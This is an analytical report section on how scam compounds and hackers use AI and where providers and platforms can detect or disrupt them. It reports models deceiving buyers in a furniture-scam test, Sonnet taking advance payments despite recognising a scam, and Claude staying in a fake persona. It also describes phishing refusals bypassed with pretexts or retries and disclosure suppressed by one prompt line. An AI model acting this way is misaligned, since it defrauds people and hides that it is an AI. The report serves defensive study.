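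Reported losses have so far been close to Deloitte's forecast. PPC Land reports that losses reported to the FBI rose 26% in 2025, to $20.9 billion. Deloitte's growth rate of 32% a year would have produced $21.4 billion. But losses would now have to grow by about 38% a year to reach $40 billion in 2027. If they keep growing at 26%, they will reach about $33 billion that year.

Even if losses reach $40 billion, that won't show that AI caused the increase. Complaints that referred to AI accounted for $893 million in losses in 2025, about 4% of the total. For investment scams, iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* gives a figure of $632 million out of $8.6 billion, or about 7%. The FBI said its AI figures might be too low, and they almost certainly are, because victims can't report AI use they didn't notice.

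A larger estimate from the Consumer Federation of America doesn't settle the matter. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) gives the federation's figure for AI-enabled fraud as $6.3 billion. Both that figure and the federation's total for all online scams and crimes are about seven times the FBI's corresponding figures. The federation appears to have scaled up the same complaints to allow for unreported losses, so its estimate would still leave out any AI use that victims didn't notice.

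Deloitte's forecast for business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a boss or supplier to get a payment, is doing much worse. Deloitte singled out this crime as especially open to AI, but losses were about $2.7 billion in 2022 and, according to ASIS International, $3 billion in 2025. They would have to almost quadruple in two years to reach the forecast of $11.5 billion. That was Deloitte's aggressive scenario, but such slow growth still suggests that AI's ability to do a task is a poor guide to how fast the crime will grow. Perhaps emails written without AI were already convincing enough, or companies got better at checking payments.

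### What spread first, and to whom

Translation spread quickly through the compounds, though few people would have listed it as a dangerous AI capability. It cost little or nothing and solved a problem that came up in every chat. Face swapping appeared at about the same time but remained a tool for occasional calls, and software that runs a whole courtship is still rare. The evidence for this pattern is strong because interviews with insiders and OpenAI's account records both show it.

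Translation may not be the first use of AI in other crimes, since a gang that defrauds people in its own city doesn't need it. A more general prediction is that criminals first adopt whichever use of AI removes their most frequent obstacle, as long as it takes little money or effort to try.

Organised groups with working routines also seem to gain early. A compound has scripts, trainers and supervisors, so it can turn one worker's useful prompt into a rule for everyone. The evidence for this is weaker, because nobody has compared compounds with lone scammers, who may have started using AI just as early without anyone interviewing them. *ScamGPT*, by Swartz, Marwick and Larson, suggests that generative AI also brought in newcomers, by letting some Southeast Asian networks move into online scams they had lacked the capacity to run profitably. That may be true of some networks, but the large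 compounds were making money before ChatGPT existed.

Vendors then sell the tools to people who couldn't build them. The payments to 007TG and Haotian are good evidence that scam networks buy AI products, and Haotian's remote installation shows how little skill a buyer needs. It is much less certain how much the buyers gain. Forecasters should still pay attention to vendors, because many more people can use a program when it comes with a support team on Telegram than when it needs an engineer.

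### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a technology makes possible beyond what existing tools allow. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a way to assess it for open models, which anyone can download. Under this method, an analyst identifies the threat, describes how serious it already is and what defences exist, and then shows what the model adds. The analyst also considers how easily defenders could respond and states the assumptions behind the answer.

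Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. A study of spear phishing, which uses messages tailored to one person, left out existing defences and gave no evidence of what the models added. It therefore can't show that open models increased the risk, though the omissions don't make it wrong. The approach has since gained support, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus that marginal risk is the right test for openness.

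The same test works for the compounds' tools. For translation, it means comparing ChatGPT with Google Translate. ChatGPT gives scammers more control over tone and leaves fewer of the grammar mistakes that used to warn people that something was wrong. The marginal risk in any one chat is probably modest, but it applies to almost every chat.

Face swapping adds fairly little for a large compound, which can afford to hire someone to take the calls, and more for a small team that can't. It adds most when the scammer has to look like a particular person, such as the crown prince of Dubai, because no hired model could do that. Kapoor and colleagues likewise found considerable marginal risk in fake sexual images, partly because open models can make such images of specific people.

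Forecasts should compare automated chat with a captive worker who already uses ChatGPT. So far automation adds little, because captives are cheap and software hasn't been shown to bring in more money. It could eventually add the most, since it would remove the limit on how many people a scam company can court. If it also reduced trafficking, that part of the total harm would fall, but a calculation based only on scam victims' losses would miss the reduction.

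The answer also depends on whether the analyst measures one company's models or all of them together. OpenAI's models would add almost nothing for a vendor that can switch to Gemini or DeepSeek, and the same holds for Google's and DeepSeek's models. But if all of them disappeared, a worker who speaks no English would have to go back to Google Translate. Each company could therefore correctly conclude that its own models add very little risk, even though the combined risk is not small.

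AI companies already reason this way about graver harms. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) quotes a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards when another developer has released a high-risk system without comparable ones. To prevent a race to the bottom, the clause allows this only if the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm and OpenAI stays more protective than the other developer.

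Ordinary scams mostly fall outside AI developers' safety frameworks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most of these frameworks focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, advanced cyberattacks, and AI that acts autonomously. One framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) considers only outcomes that are catastrophic and "net new", meaning that existing tools can't produce them. Romance baiting wouldn't count as "net new", because compounds were doing it before ChatGPT. A company could therefore follow such a framework carefully without examining the use of AI that spread fastest in the compounds.

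### Time to adapt

Risk also depends on how the rest of society responds. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) traces a chain from a capability's development through its diffusion and use to the initial harm and the wider impact. Governments and companies can try to control development and diffusion, or they can adapt by making misuse harder, stopping it from succeeding or limiting the damage. To adapt to phishing, for example, a company could hide its employees' contact details, train them to spot suspicious emails and restrict what each of them can access. Two forecasters who agree about the models could therefore predict very different losses because they expect different defences.

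Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* argues that society should use the "adaptation buffer", the time between when a capability first appears in the best models and when it reaches widely available ones. This buffer exists because the first model with a capability is expensive to build, but copying that capability soon becomes much cheaper.

Chat scams had hardly any buffer, since scammers were sending ChatGPT's text to targets within eight months of its release. Toner is writing about hacking and biological weapons, where companies can test for such abilities and hold a model back. No company would hold back a chatbot because it could write a friendly message in Turkish, so defences against that kind of misuse have to be ready before release or catch up afterwards.

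In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan say they expect AI to change ordinary work slowly, because companies have to redesign products and procedures, but note that attackers can skip that redesign. The compounds only partly fit this pattern. They had no lawyers or regulators to satisfy, but they quickly adopted only the uses that fitted their existing routine, and they have been far slower to automate the chats.

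### Hackers and the 832 banned accounts

Cyberattacks resemble scams in some ways, but hackers have used AI differently. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matched each user's requests to Claude with techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. It also scored each account's risk based on the user's intent and skill, what the model could contribute, and the actual or possible damage.

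Most of the hackers used Claude to prepare for attacks. About 67% used it to help write malware, and only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it to move through a victim's network (lateral movement). But between the first and second six months of the year, phishing became less common and looking up accounts inside a victim's network became more common. The share of users with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% to 56%.

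Skill was a poor guide to what people did with AI. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Guru and colleagues also saw more low- and medium-skilled users working inside live networks, so the NCSC's 2024 prediction about lateral movement now looks too cautious.

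These are accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in detail, so they don't represent hackers in general. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk. The score also relies on Anthropic's classifiers and Claude's assessment of each user's skill. A high score doesn't mean an attack succeeded.

Later cases strengthen the evidence for this trend. In November 2025 Anthropic disrupted an espionage campaign in which Claude carried out most of the steps itself. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that this method has since spread from state groups to criminals and lone individuals, helped by free software that reproduces much of the setup. In one intrusion, the attackers used a single stolen access token to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how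 Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) describes two people, apparently undergraduates in China, who used groups of AI agents to target roughly fifty organisations.

Hackers have thus handed complex work to AI within about a year, while compounds have kept using people to chat with targets for four years. Labour costs probably explain much of the difference. Skilled hackers are scarce and expensive, so replacing them with software saves a lot of money, whereas a compound would save less by replacing captives. Each hacking command also produces a clear result, but when an AI courts someone, the effect of a wrong message may not be apparent for weeks.

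In both crimes, people have tended to handle the most consequential step themselves. The espionage group's operators directed the final theft of data, and senior staff in scam compounds run the Sinker.

### How far the comparison goes

The conditions that helped chatbots spread through the compounds are partly present in hacking and mostly absent in biological weapons:

| | Scam chat | Cyberattack | Biological weapon |
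|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed of feedback** | Minutes for a reply, days to months for a payment | Often seconds or minutes | Weeks or months |
| **Number of attempts** | Very many; one worker reached about 1,700 people a day | Very many, with automated scanning | Few |
| **Cost of a failure** | Almost none | Usually low, though it can alert the defenders | High: lost materials, injury or arrest |
| **Expertise needed** | Little | High in the past, now falling | High, including practical laboratory skill |
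| **How harmless a request looks** | Like ordinary conversation | Often like security testing or programming | Specialised, but often like legitimate research |

A scam worker who gets a bad answer from ChatGPT loses one target and tries again, but someone making a biological weapon can't learn that way. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that AI may make information easier to get, but an attacker still needs materials, specialised equipment and knowledge that comes from practice. The scam case therefore suggests that biological misuse would spread much more slowly, if at all.

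Two studies from early 2024, cited by Kapoor and colleagues, also found that language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information for a biological attack. Those results are badly out of date. Toner quotes a later safety document in which OpenAI said its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

The requests can be hard to judge too. The Next Web reports that Anthropic described five cases in which its models might have supported biological weapons work. All involved working scientists, whom Anthropic did not accuse of meaning harm. One had asked for help with a grant application for research at a military institute that involved altering the chikungunya virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. An AI provider can at least have experts review a handful of requests like that, but it can't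 do the same for every friendly message that someone wants translated.

Biological misuse would be dangerous even if it spread slowly, because a single success could kill a great many people. Most scam messages fail, and investigators can learn from the thousands that work. Forecasts of biological misuse can't responsibly be checked by waiting for a similar record of attacks. Controlled tests of what a model lets a novice do are far more useful for judging that risk than experience with scams.

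### More of the same crime, or a different one

One reading is that AI makes old crimes more efficient. OpenAI wrote in February 2026 that those who misuse its models typically combine them with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. The Next Web summed up Anthropic's cyber cases as "cheaper attacks, not new ones", and Swartz and colleagues call generative AI a "force multiplier" for existing scams. The compounds fit this reading well, since they still use the same three stages and largely the same kind of workers. A forecaster who accepts it would expect more of the familiar types of fraud and look for limits in the supply of workers, accounts and ways to move money.

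Europol took the other view in its 2025 threat assessment, writing that technologies such as AI give criminal networks "entirely new capabilities". Greater efficiency can have this effect without any new method, because it changes which crimes are worth committing. Suppose that one in ten people who go through a full courtship pays. If each courtship costs the company $100, victims have to pay $1,000 on average for the company to break even. If software cut the cost to $5, the break-even payment would fall to $50. Even if the messages were identical, people with almost no savings would become worthwhile targets.

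There are already signs of this. The fake dating service in Cambodia, which automated part of its work, seems to have taken only a few hundred dollars from each victim. Swartz and colleagues describe a fake kidnapping call that brought in $750, and argue that automation and cloned voices have made such small sums worth pursuing.

So far, the evidence from the compounds better fits the view that AI makes existing scams more efficient than the view that it changes how they work. AI has changed hacking more fundamentally, because individuals can now run campaigns that recently took a skilled team. Scamming would undergo a similar change if a few people in an apartment could court as many targets as a guarded compound with hundreds of captives. Forecasters could look for this change by tracking the average loss per victim and the number of workers behind each scam, which would be more informative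 than another estimate of total losses.

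## What AI providers can detect and block

A few people in an apartment could run scams on that scale only if AI providers failed to stop them, and providers have several chances to do so. Dave Willner, who led OpenAI's trust and safety team in 2022 and 2023, told Reuters that chatbots generally handle a request in three safety steps: a filter checks the request, the model either helps or refuses, and another filter checks the response. Later, the provider can review everything the account has done, assign an investigator, ban the user and tell other companies. The automatic checks cover every request, but they examine only a small part of a scam. Investigators can uncover much more, though only for a few accounts.

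### When the model refuses

A model can refuse only requests it can identify as harmful. When a scam worker asks it to translate a question about someone's weekend, the request shows no sign of the scam.

In 2025, Reuters asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek for phishing emails aimed at older people. The chatbots mostly refused when the reporters made the criminal purpose plain, but all six wrote the emails after mild coaxing or a simple pretext. Reuters and Fred Heiding, a Harvard researcher, sent nine of the emails to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked.

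The refusals were also inconsistent. Grok declined to write an email asking pensioners for their life savings, then wrote one a few minutes later when the reporter repeated the request in a new chat. If a model refuses nine times out of ten and each attempt is independent, a user who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. An account with ten refusals in a row should stand out, but only to a provider that tracks refusals by account.

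Results from 2026 are better, though they mostly concern help that compounds don't need. Mai, Gausen and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute tested 14 models with series of twelve requests in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026). Each series took a romance scam, the impersonation of a company boss or an identity theft from planning to expansion. They found that 88.5% of the replies were refusals or too general to use, and only 5.6% contained material ready to use in a crime. The models helped more when the requests sounded innocent.

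Compounds already know how to plan a romance scam. They need fluent Turkish, which the study didn't test.

Refusal rates can also be misleading when the model itself conducts the conversation. In Squire's furniture test, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol Pro rarely or never refused. But Opus usually agreed that the buyer could pay on delivery, so there was no advance payment to steal. It took money in advance in 22% of the conversations in which it played the seller, compared with 65% for Sonnet and 75% for the OpenAI model.

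Models didn't always stop when they recognised the scam. Sonnet's private reasoning mentioned a possible scam in 105 conversations, and it still took the money in 65 of them. In one of these, its reasoning included "I do intend to deliver", although it had no furniture to deliver.

Meta's Muse often interrupted the sale to warn the buyer. A compound worker who got such a warning from a chatbot would not pass it on, so it could reach the target only if software ran the chat without a worker.

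### Whether the model admits to being an AI

A model could also protect a target by admitting, when asked, that it is an AI. In 2025, Gressel and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 with the instructions from their seven-day experiment, which told the model to pose as a human. They asked each model five questions, 20 times each, ranging from "Are you a bot?" to a demand that it admit to an unethical deception. The models did not admit to being an AI in any of the 300 replies.

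Newer models vary widely in how often they admit to being an AI. *RealityTest* (2026), also from the AI Security Institute, gave 17 text models roles in situations such as customer service and online dating. When someone asked directly whether they were talking to an AI, the models said so between 8% and 92% of the time, depending on the model. But an app's developer can easily suppress these admissions. One sentence telling the model never to say it was an AI cut the rate to between 3% and 27% in the six best performers, which included speech models.

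Many people wouldn't ask directly whether they were talking to an AI anyway. The researchers asked more than 750 people in 49 countries to write or say what they would use to find out. They asked directly in only 31% of the responses. Direct questions were rarer in dating scenarios, probably because a real match might take offence.

Even if language models always admitted to being AI, this would protect targets only from automated chats. A worker who pastes text from ChatGPT can truthfully answer no when a target asks, "Are you a bot?" Gressel and colleagues suggest that targets set their chat partner a task at which people outperform language models, such as counting objects, but the worker could do that too.

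### What a content filter sees

Content filters flag individual messages or replies as harmful. To test them, Gressel and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 250 romance-baiting dialogues, each covering seven days with 30 to 50 messages a day. The dialogues followed a scam playbook but stopped before anyone asked for money. Three experts on these scams reviewed 40% of the dialogues for realism. The researchers then ran every message through three filters that companies offer to developers, and counted a dialogue as flagged if a filter flagged any message in it.

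| Share of dialogues flagged | Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Moderation API (OpenAI) | Perspective (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online shopping scams | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chats | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

None of the flags on romance baiting were for fraud, so the researchers counted no true detections. For example, one message affectionately teased someone about being awkward, and OpenAI's filter labelled it harassment.

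The results for Llama Guard are the most informative because the other two filters look mainly for abusive language and, unsurprisingly, missed the tax scams as well. Llama Guard can detect fraud when a message threatens someone or demands payment, but the first weeks of romance baiting contain no such messages.

OpenAI's filter flagged 47 times as many romance-baiting dialogues as ordinary chats, but a difference in length may explain most of that gap. A seven-day dialogue contains 210 to 350 messages, so one mistaken flag in every 1,000 to 1,700 messages would be enough to produce the 18.8% flag rate. The paper doesn't give the length of the ordinary chats. If they were much shorter, a real couple's messages over a week might set off the filter as often as the romance-baiting dialogues did.

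These are 2025 results for filters sold to developers, and AI providers may use better ones internally. Newer tests let a model follow the conversation as it develops. *Beyond Detection* (2026) tested five models as monitors for AI-generated manipulation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stepped in during 231 of 240 scam conversations and 1 of 60 legitimate ones. Results for the other models varied widely. A small Qwen model never stepped in during a scam, and GPT-4o stepped in during 12 of the 60 legitimate conversations.

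Predicting how a real scam will develop is harder. *PreScam* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell from the early conversation that a scam was nearing its end. Smaller models trained for the task did much better than general language models without such training. Even strong language models were only moderately good at predicting the scammer's next move.

### Why the whole account matters

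As with deepfake checks on video calls, even a very accurate filter would mostly flag innocent people. No provider has published the share of accounts that belong to scammers, but suppose it is 1 in 10,000. A filter that catches 99% of scam accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others would then flag about 100 innocent accounts for every scam account it caught.

Suppose 100 of a million accounts belong to scammers. A filter that catches 99% of scammers and wrongly flags 1% of other users will flag 99 scammers and 9,999 innocent users, so only about 1% of the flagged accounts will belong to scammers. With Claude Sonnet 4.6's results in *Beyond Detection*, that share would be about 0.6%. This figure is very uncertain because the test included only 60 legitimate conversations, so the true rate of false alarms could be anywhere from almost zero to about 9%.

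Combining signals changes this. Suppose the provider also checks whether an account shares a device or payment details with one it has already banned. If that is true of 80% of scam accounts and 0.1% of innocent ones, few innocent users will fail both tests:

| | Scam accounts | Innocent accounts | Share belonging to scammers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the filter | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
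| Also linked to a banned account | 79 | 10 | 89% |

If the provider reviewed only the accounts that failed both tests, it would miss 21 scammers instead of one, but the list would be short enough for people to check. At 15 minutes per account, the review would take 22 hours, compared with about 2,500 hours for everything the filter flagged.

This works so well because the example treats the two signals as independent. In practice, the same innocent people may trigger both. An exporter in Phnom Penh might use ChatGPT to write friendly messages to foreign customers from an office whose internet connection a scam company once used. If 2% of the innocent users flagged by the filter had a link to a banned account, rather than 0.1%, the final list would include 200 of them, and only 28% of the accounts on it would belong to scammers.

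Providers can also reduce errors by considering an account's history. If a filter wrongly flags an average of one in 1,000 harmless messages, someone who sends 1,000 of them has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once. If the provider acts only after five flags, the chance of wrongly acting against that person is about 0.4%. The one-flag rule used in the filter test would therefore be a poor basis for banning anyone.

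Account-level detection works best when scammers use the same ChatGPT account for office work and for messages to victims. An account used to write love letters as three different women and to keep records of workers' fines is much more suspicious than any single letter. A provider sees less of this activity when the messages come through a vendor's API account, or when a scam company spreads its work over many accounts.

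### How two networks came to light

OpenAI's investigation of the network around Poipet began with a lead from WhatsApp, though OpenAI doesn't say what the lead contained. Targets may complain to a messaging service, but they usually don't know which AI model the scammer used. The messaging service can therefore identify suspicious phone numbers before anything in a ChatGPT account looks wrong.

A lead like this also directs investigators to accounts that are much more likely to belong to scammers. If one in ten of those accounts does, about 92% of the ones flagged by the filter from the example would belong to scammers, instead of 1%.

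OpenAI banned the accounts, shared what it had learned with other companies and the authorities, and took unspecified steps to make it harder for the users to return. According to the chats, some victims had lost thousands of dollars each, but OpenAI couldn't verify the losses and did not mention any arrests or recovered money in its account of the case.

The scam case in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved a Chinese app studio, not a compound. The studio ran more than 20 dating apps and told customers that everyone on them was human, but about three-quarters of the profiles were invented and Claude wrote their messages. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people, who had to buy in-app coins to keep chatting. The studio paid real people to make video calls and follow customers on social media.

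This is much closer to end-to-end automation than anything investigators have described in the compounds, although it sold the chats themselves and did not lead people to a fake investment. Claude produced about 2.36 million messages in the two weeks, or at most 94 per customer.

No single chat showed what was wrong, because the studio's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-play or companion app, and the payments and false advertising did not appear in the conversations. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled. In a few of them, it noted the harm in its reasoning but still replied as the persona.

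Anthropic doesn't say what first drew its attention to the studio. Most of the studio's accounts came through Chinese networks that resell access to AI models, and Anthropic says its general checks for account abuse often catch such accounts. Anthropic may therefore have noticed the studio because of the resold access rather than the fake romance.

Anthropic banned the accounts of the studio and its employees. It also alerted the AI companies whose models suggested replies for the paid workers and made profile pictures, and gave Apple and Google details of the apps. Sharing this information was especially important because each company saw only part of the operation. For example, a provider asked for a portrait of a smiling woman has no reason to suspect a scam.

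### How long a ban lasts

In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that large scam centres very often try to restart after being disrupted, changing some of their behaviour. It did not say how quickly they succeed.

Anthropic has reported how quickly some banned users with other aims returned. In May 2026, it banned the operator of a platform that gave biologists covert access to Claude. The operator was back within days, then changed the platform to send sensitive questions to more permissive models. Anthropic also banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fake accounts that it says the Chinese technology company Alibaba was using to copy Claude's abilities. Alibaba quickly switched to a second pool. Few compounds have Alibaba's resources, but they already buy identities and social media accounts in bulk, so replacing a ChatGPT account shouldn't be hard.

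With a ban alone, a scam company therefore probably loses some chats, a little money and perhaps a day's work. It loses much more if the AI provider's information helps WhatsApp remove the accounts its scammers use to talk to victims. OpenAI and Meta, which owns WhatsApp, have each shared information that led to further investigations and bans.

Chatbots also help people avoid scams. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them. The company said people use it to identify scams millions of times a month, and that ChatGPT had correctly identified each scam operation in OpenAI's report for at least one user.

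OpenAI's estimate is hard to interpret because the company does not explain how it counted, and "up to" makes three the upper limit. OpenAI can count only the scam use it recognises, so if it misses half, the true ratio is at most one and a half checks by the public for each use by a scammer. The two uses also differ in their effects. Someone may check a text message they would have ignored anyway, while a scammer may use one translation to keep a victim who is about to lose their life savings. Still, the estimate is a good reason not to make chatbots refuse every conversation that looks like a scam, since many come from people asking for help.

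### Checking API customers and vendors

The identity checks that Di Girolamo recommends for API customers would make it harder for vendors to operate anonymously. A provider could ask for company documents and verify them before opening an account. This would have exposed KT, whose supposed Singaporean company isn't registered, but not HiSeven, the registered company probably behind 007TG.

Criminals can also use somebody else's account. Anthropic describes hackers who stole a company's API key and used it for about three weeks. It also found a reseller that, within days, passed on tens of thousands of messages from more than a dozen unrelated customers. Checking the reseller's identity would have shown Anthropic who held the account but not who was writing the messages.

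Identity checks burden honest customers. A student with an idea for an app may have no company documents, and a provider that stores copies of passports becomes a target for thieves. Providers could reasonably let people try the API with few formalities and ask for proof of identity once their use grows. A scam software suite with customers in several compounds would soon reach that level of use.

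Providers could also require vendors to assign each customer a separate code and include that code with every request. OpenAI could then cut off one scam company without interrupting the exporters who use the same program. A dishonest vendor could give a banned customer a new code, but a sudden series of new customers who behave exactly like the banned one would be suspicious.

A provider might learn more about some products from their advertising than from their chats. The instructions to Claude made the dating studio's apps look like ordinary role-play, but the advertising promised real people. A provider that allows companion apps could ask to see how each one is advertised before letting it send millions of messages. This would take staff time and delay honest developers, so it makes sense only for large customers. But the studio spread its use over many throwaway accounts, so a provider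 would have to link them to see how large the customer was.

### The costs of reading whole conversations

Gressel and colleagues recommend long-horizon detection, which looks for a pattern across a conversation, such as intimacy that grows unusually fast and then turns to money. This suits romance baiting better than filtering single messages. But the provider never sees the conversation turn to money if a person takes over from the AI first. The provider also sees little of the pattern if a worker pastes only the last few messages into each new chat.

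The method requires the provider to store and analyse weeks of private conversation. Some business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider doesn't keep their text. A hospital or law firm may need such an agreement, but the covert biology platform also used a zero-retention service to hide what its users were doing. Anthropic concludes that safe access to its most powerful biology tools requires some data retention. The case for requiring retention for translation is weaker, because each account can do less harm and far more innocent people would lose their privacy.

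About half of the text in a scam chat comes from the target. A Japanese doctor who tells an attractive stranger that he is lonely has not agreed to let OpenAI read his messages, though he would probably be glad if somebody did. Long-distance couples who translate their messages with a chatbot would gain nothing from having them read. Automated analysis that shows an investigator only the strongest cases would reduce the intrusion, but somebody would still have to read those chats before the provider could fairly ban anyone.

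Mistaken bans are most likely to affect people whose honest use looks like a scam, including migrants writing to partners abroad, matchmaking agencies and sales teams with foreign customers. A small business that is wrongly banned could lose its records and several days' work. When a provider is only fairly sure that an account is being used for scams, it can limit how many messages the account sends or ask the user for an explanation, and ban the account only after an investigator has reviewed the case, although this would let scammers keep their accounts a little longer.

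Willner told Reuters that AI companies balance doing too much against doing too little partly to keep their products competitive. A company can see when honest customers leave, but a scam victim may never know which provider's model the scammer used. A company that considers only its own revenue will therefore probably do too little to stop scams.

### When scammers switch to a downloaded model

As AI providers become stricter, scam companies have more reason to use models that nobody can cut off. Two of the 14 models in the study by Mai and colleagues were downloadable ones altered to remove their safeguards. These two produced ready-to-use criminal material in 22.5% of replies, about four times the average for all 14. In Squire's test, three downloadable Chinese models, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM, got money from the guarded buyer most often.

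The compounds' fear of Chinese surveillance need not keep them from using these models. A copy that runs on a company's own computer doesn't have to send any data to the model's developer. Scam companies that understand this could use DeepSeek without defeating the purpose of their own rule.

Downloaded models have to be set up and maintained, and running a good one for hundreds of workers at once takes expensive hardware. A large syndicate with its own AI specialists could manage this easily, as could a vendor that can spread the cost over many customers. It would be harder for a small team that uses the free version of ChatGPT, at least until a vendor offered cheap access to such a model. Strict bans would therefore put the most pressure on small operations and give vendors more business.

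Providers also can't see a scam once it moves to a downloaded model. OpenAI knows what it does about the Poipet network because the scammers used ChatGPT for so much of their work. Investigators could delay banning an account and watch it to find the rest of the network. But OpenAI would then be knowingly translating messages for scammers while victims were still sending money.

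## Where else the operations can be disrupted

AI providers can't cut off a scam company that runs a downloaded model, but the company still needs accounts to find victims, an internet connection, a way to move the money and somewhere to work. Other companies supply most of these. Cutting off a supplier disrupts the scam company most when that supplier has few rivals and takes a long time to replace. Somebody also has to be willing to take on the burden of acting, and several crackdowns have failed because nobody was.

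Tool vendors are poor targets because there are so many of them. When 007TG closed, its customers could switch to a rival almost at once. The marketplaces where vendors advertise are fewer and larger. *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy* (Reddick, 2026) reports that Xinbi, a guarantee marketplace, had more than 4,600 vendors in September 2026.

### Marketplaces that depend on Telegram and Tether

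Huione Guarantee, where Haotian was a merchant, was the largest of these markets. It handled at least $31 billion in transactions, according to *Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams*, a RUSI commentary by Tom Robinson, who founded the cryptocurrency tracing company Elliptic. On 1 May 2025, the US Treasury named Huione's parent company a primary money laundering concern, a step towards cutting it off from American banks. Twelve days later, Telegram banned Huione and Xinbi.

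Huione's vendors already had other markets to move to. Huione itself had bought 30% of one, Tudou Guarantee, in December 2024 (The Hacker News, *Tudou Guarantee Marketplace*, 2026). According to *The Tudou Succession* (d'Eon, 2026), activity on Tudou rose about seventyfold after the ban. Xinbi was back on Telegram within days, and within weeks more than 30 markets were competing for Huione's vendors. *Telegram Hosting World's Largest Darknet Market* (Schneier) quotes a WIRED report that Tudou and Xinbi together came to handle almost $2 billion a month, and that the markets as a whole had grown larger than ever.

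Telegram didn't repeat the ban. It said it had decided to stop prohibiting guarantee markets because they gave Chinese users a way around government limits on moving money abroad. Some users may want that, but RUSI notes that merchants also sold tasers and electrified shackles.

Tudou closed in January 2026 under pressure from Chinese police. American Banker's *$12 billion crypto scam market Tudou shuts down* links the closure to the downfall of Chen Zhi, the founder of Prince Holding Group. But a rival called Tiancheng said it had paid about $5 million for Tudou's main channels and other assets, and it kept more than 570,000 of the channels' members. The number of messages in the channels fell in January but was rising again by early March.

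The price is Tiancheng's own claim, but it suggests that an audience is much harder to replace than software. If Telegram had deleted the channels, Tiancheng would have had to build that audience itself.

The United States moved against Xinbi in September 2026. A court authorised the seizure of its Telegram channels, and the main one went offline. The Treasury Department announced sanctions the same week in *Treasury Cracks Down on Transnational Criminal Organization Behind Cyber Scam Operations*. Investigators also seized $52.8 million from 52 wallets with help from Tether. Tether issues USDT, the stablecoin (a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar) that these markets use for payments.

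RUSI had estimated Xinbi's trade at $35 million a day, so the seizure equaled about a day and a half of trade. About $12 million of the seized money came from two wallets that Xinbi used to collect vendor payments, and losing that probably hurt the operators more than losing the rest. Xinbi told users it would switch to USDD, a stablecoin that is harder to seize. Some of its merchants may also have already had an alternative to Telegram, because they allegedly used SafeW, an encrypted messaging app whose maker the Treasury also sanctioned. Robinson told Reddick that Xinbi would probably try to relaunch but would find it very challenging under sanctions.

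It is hard to tell whether two years of closures have reduced the trade. After Tudou closed, Xinbi was handling $35 million a day, or about $1 billion a month, which is roughly half of what the two markets had handled together. The rest may have disappeared, or it may have moved to smaller markets that analysts track less closely.

Robinson argues that governments should require Telegram and similar platforms to shut down these markets, and require Tether and other issuers to freeze the wallets. His company sells wallet tracing and would gain from such a rule, but the argument is sound, because dozens of markets can replace one another while nearly all of them have relied on Telegram and Tether. The rule would burden both companies and any honest trader whose money Tether froze by mistake, so it would need a quick appeals process.

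### Electricity, internet and satellite links

The power cut that led to Okindo's release from KK Park shows that a neighbouring country can put pressure on a compound without entering it. But a compound with money can buy generators, and cutting power to a whole border district also affects homes and clinics. Thai telecoms companies face a similar problem with mobile signals. Manantan's *The AI Paradox* describes a continuing crackdown by one of them, True Corporation, on internet and mobile signals along the borders with Myanmar, Laos and Cambodia.

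Satellite internet lets compounds get around such measures. SpaceX's Starlink is the largest internet provider in Myanmar, according to the Associated Press. It cut off scam centres in a widely publicised crackdown in autumn 2025, but scammers in at least 13 of the 25 newly built compounds were using it between early March and the end of May 2026.

Scam compounds can get replacement satellite dishes. Koroleva reports that smugglers ship satellite equipment hidden among ordinary cargo through the seas between Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines, and d'Eon found Starlink terminals for sale in the guarantee marketplaces.

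Starlink is still one of the more promising places to act. A remote compound has few good substitutes for it, and the company needs a dish's rough location to serve it. Reporters linked Starlink connections to compounds using device data and satellite images from International Justice Mission, an anti-trafficking nonprofit. If outsiders can do this, Starlink presumably can too, and more quickly. Starlink did not respond to the reporters' detailed questions.

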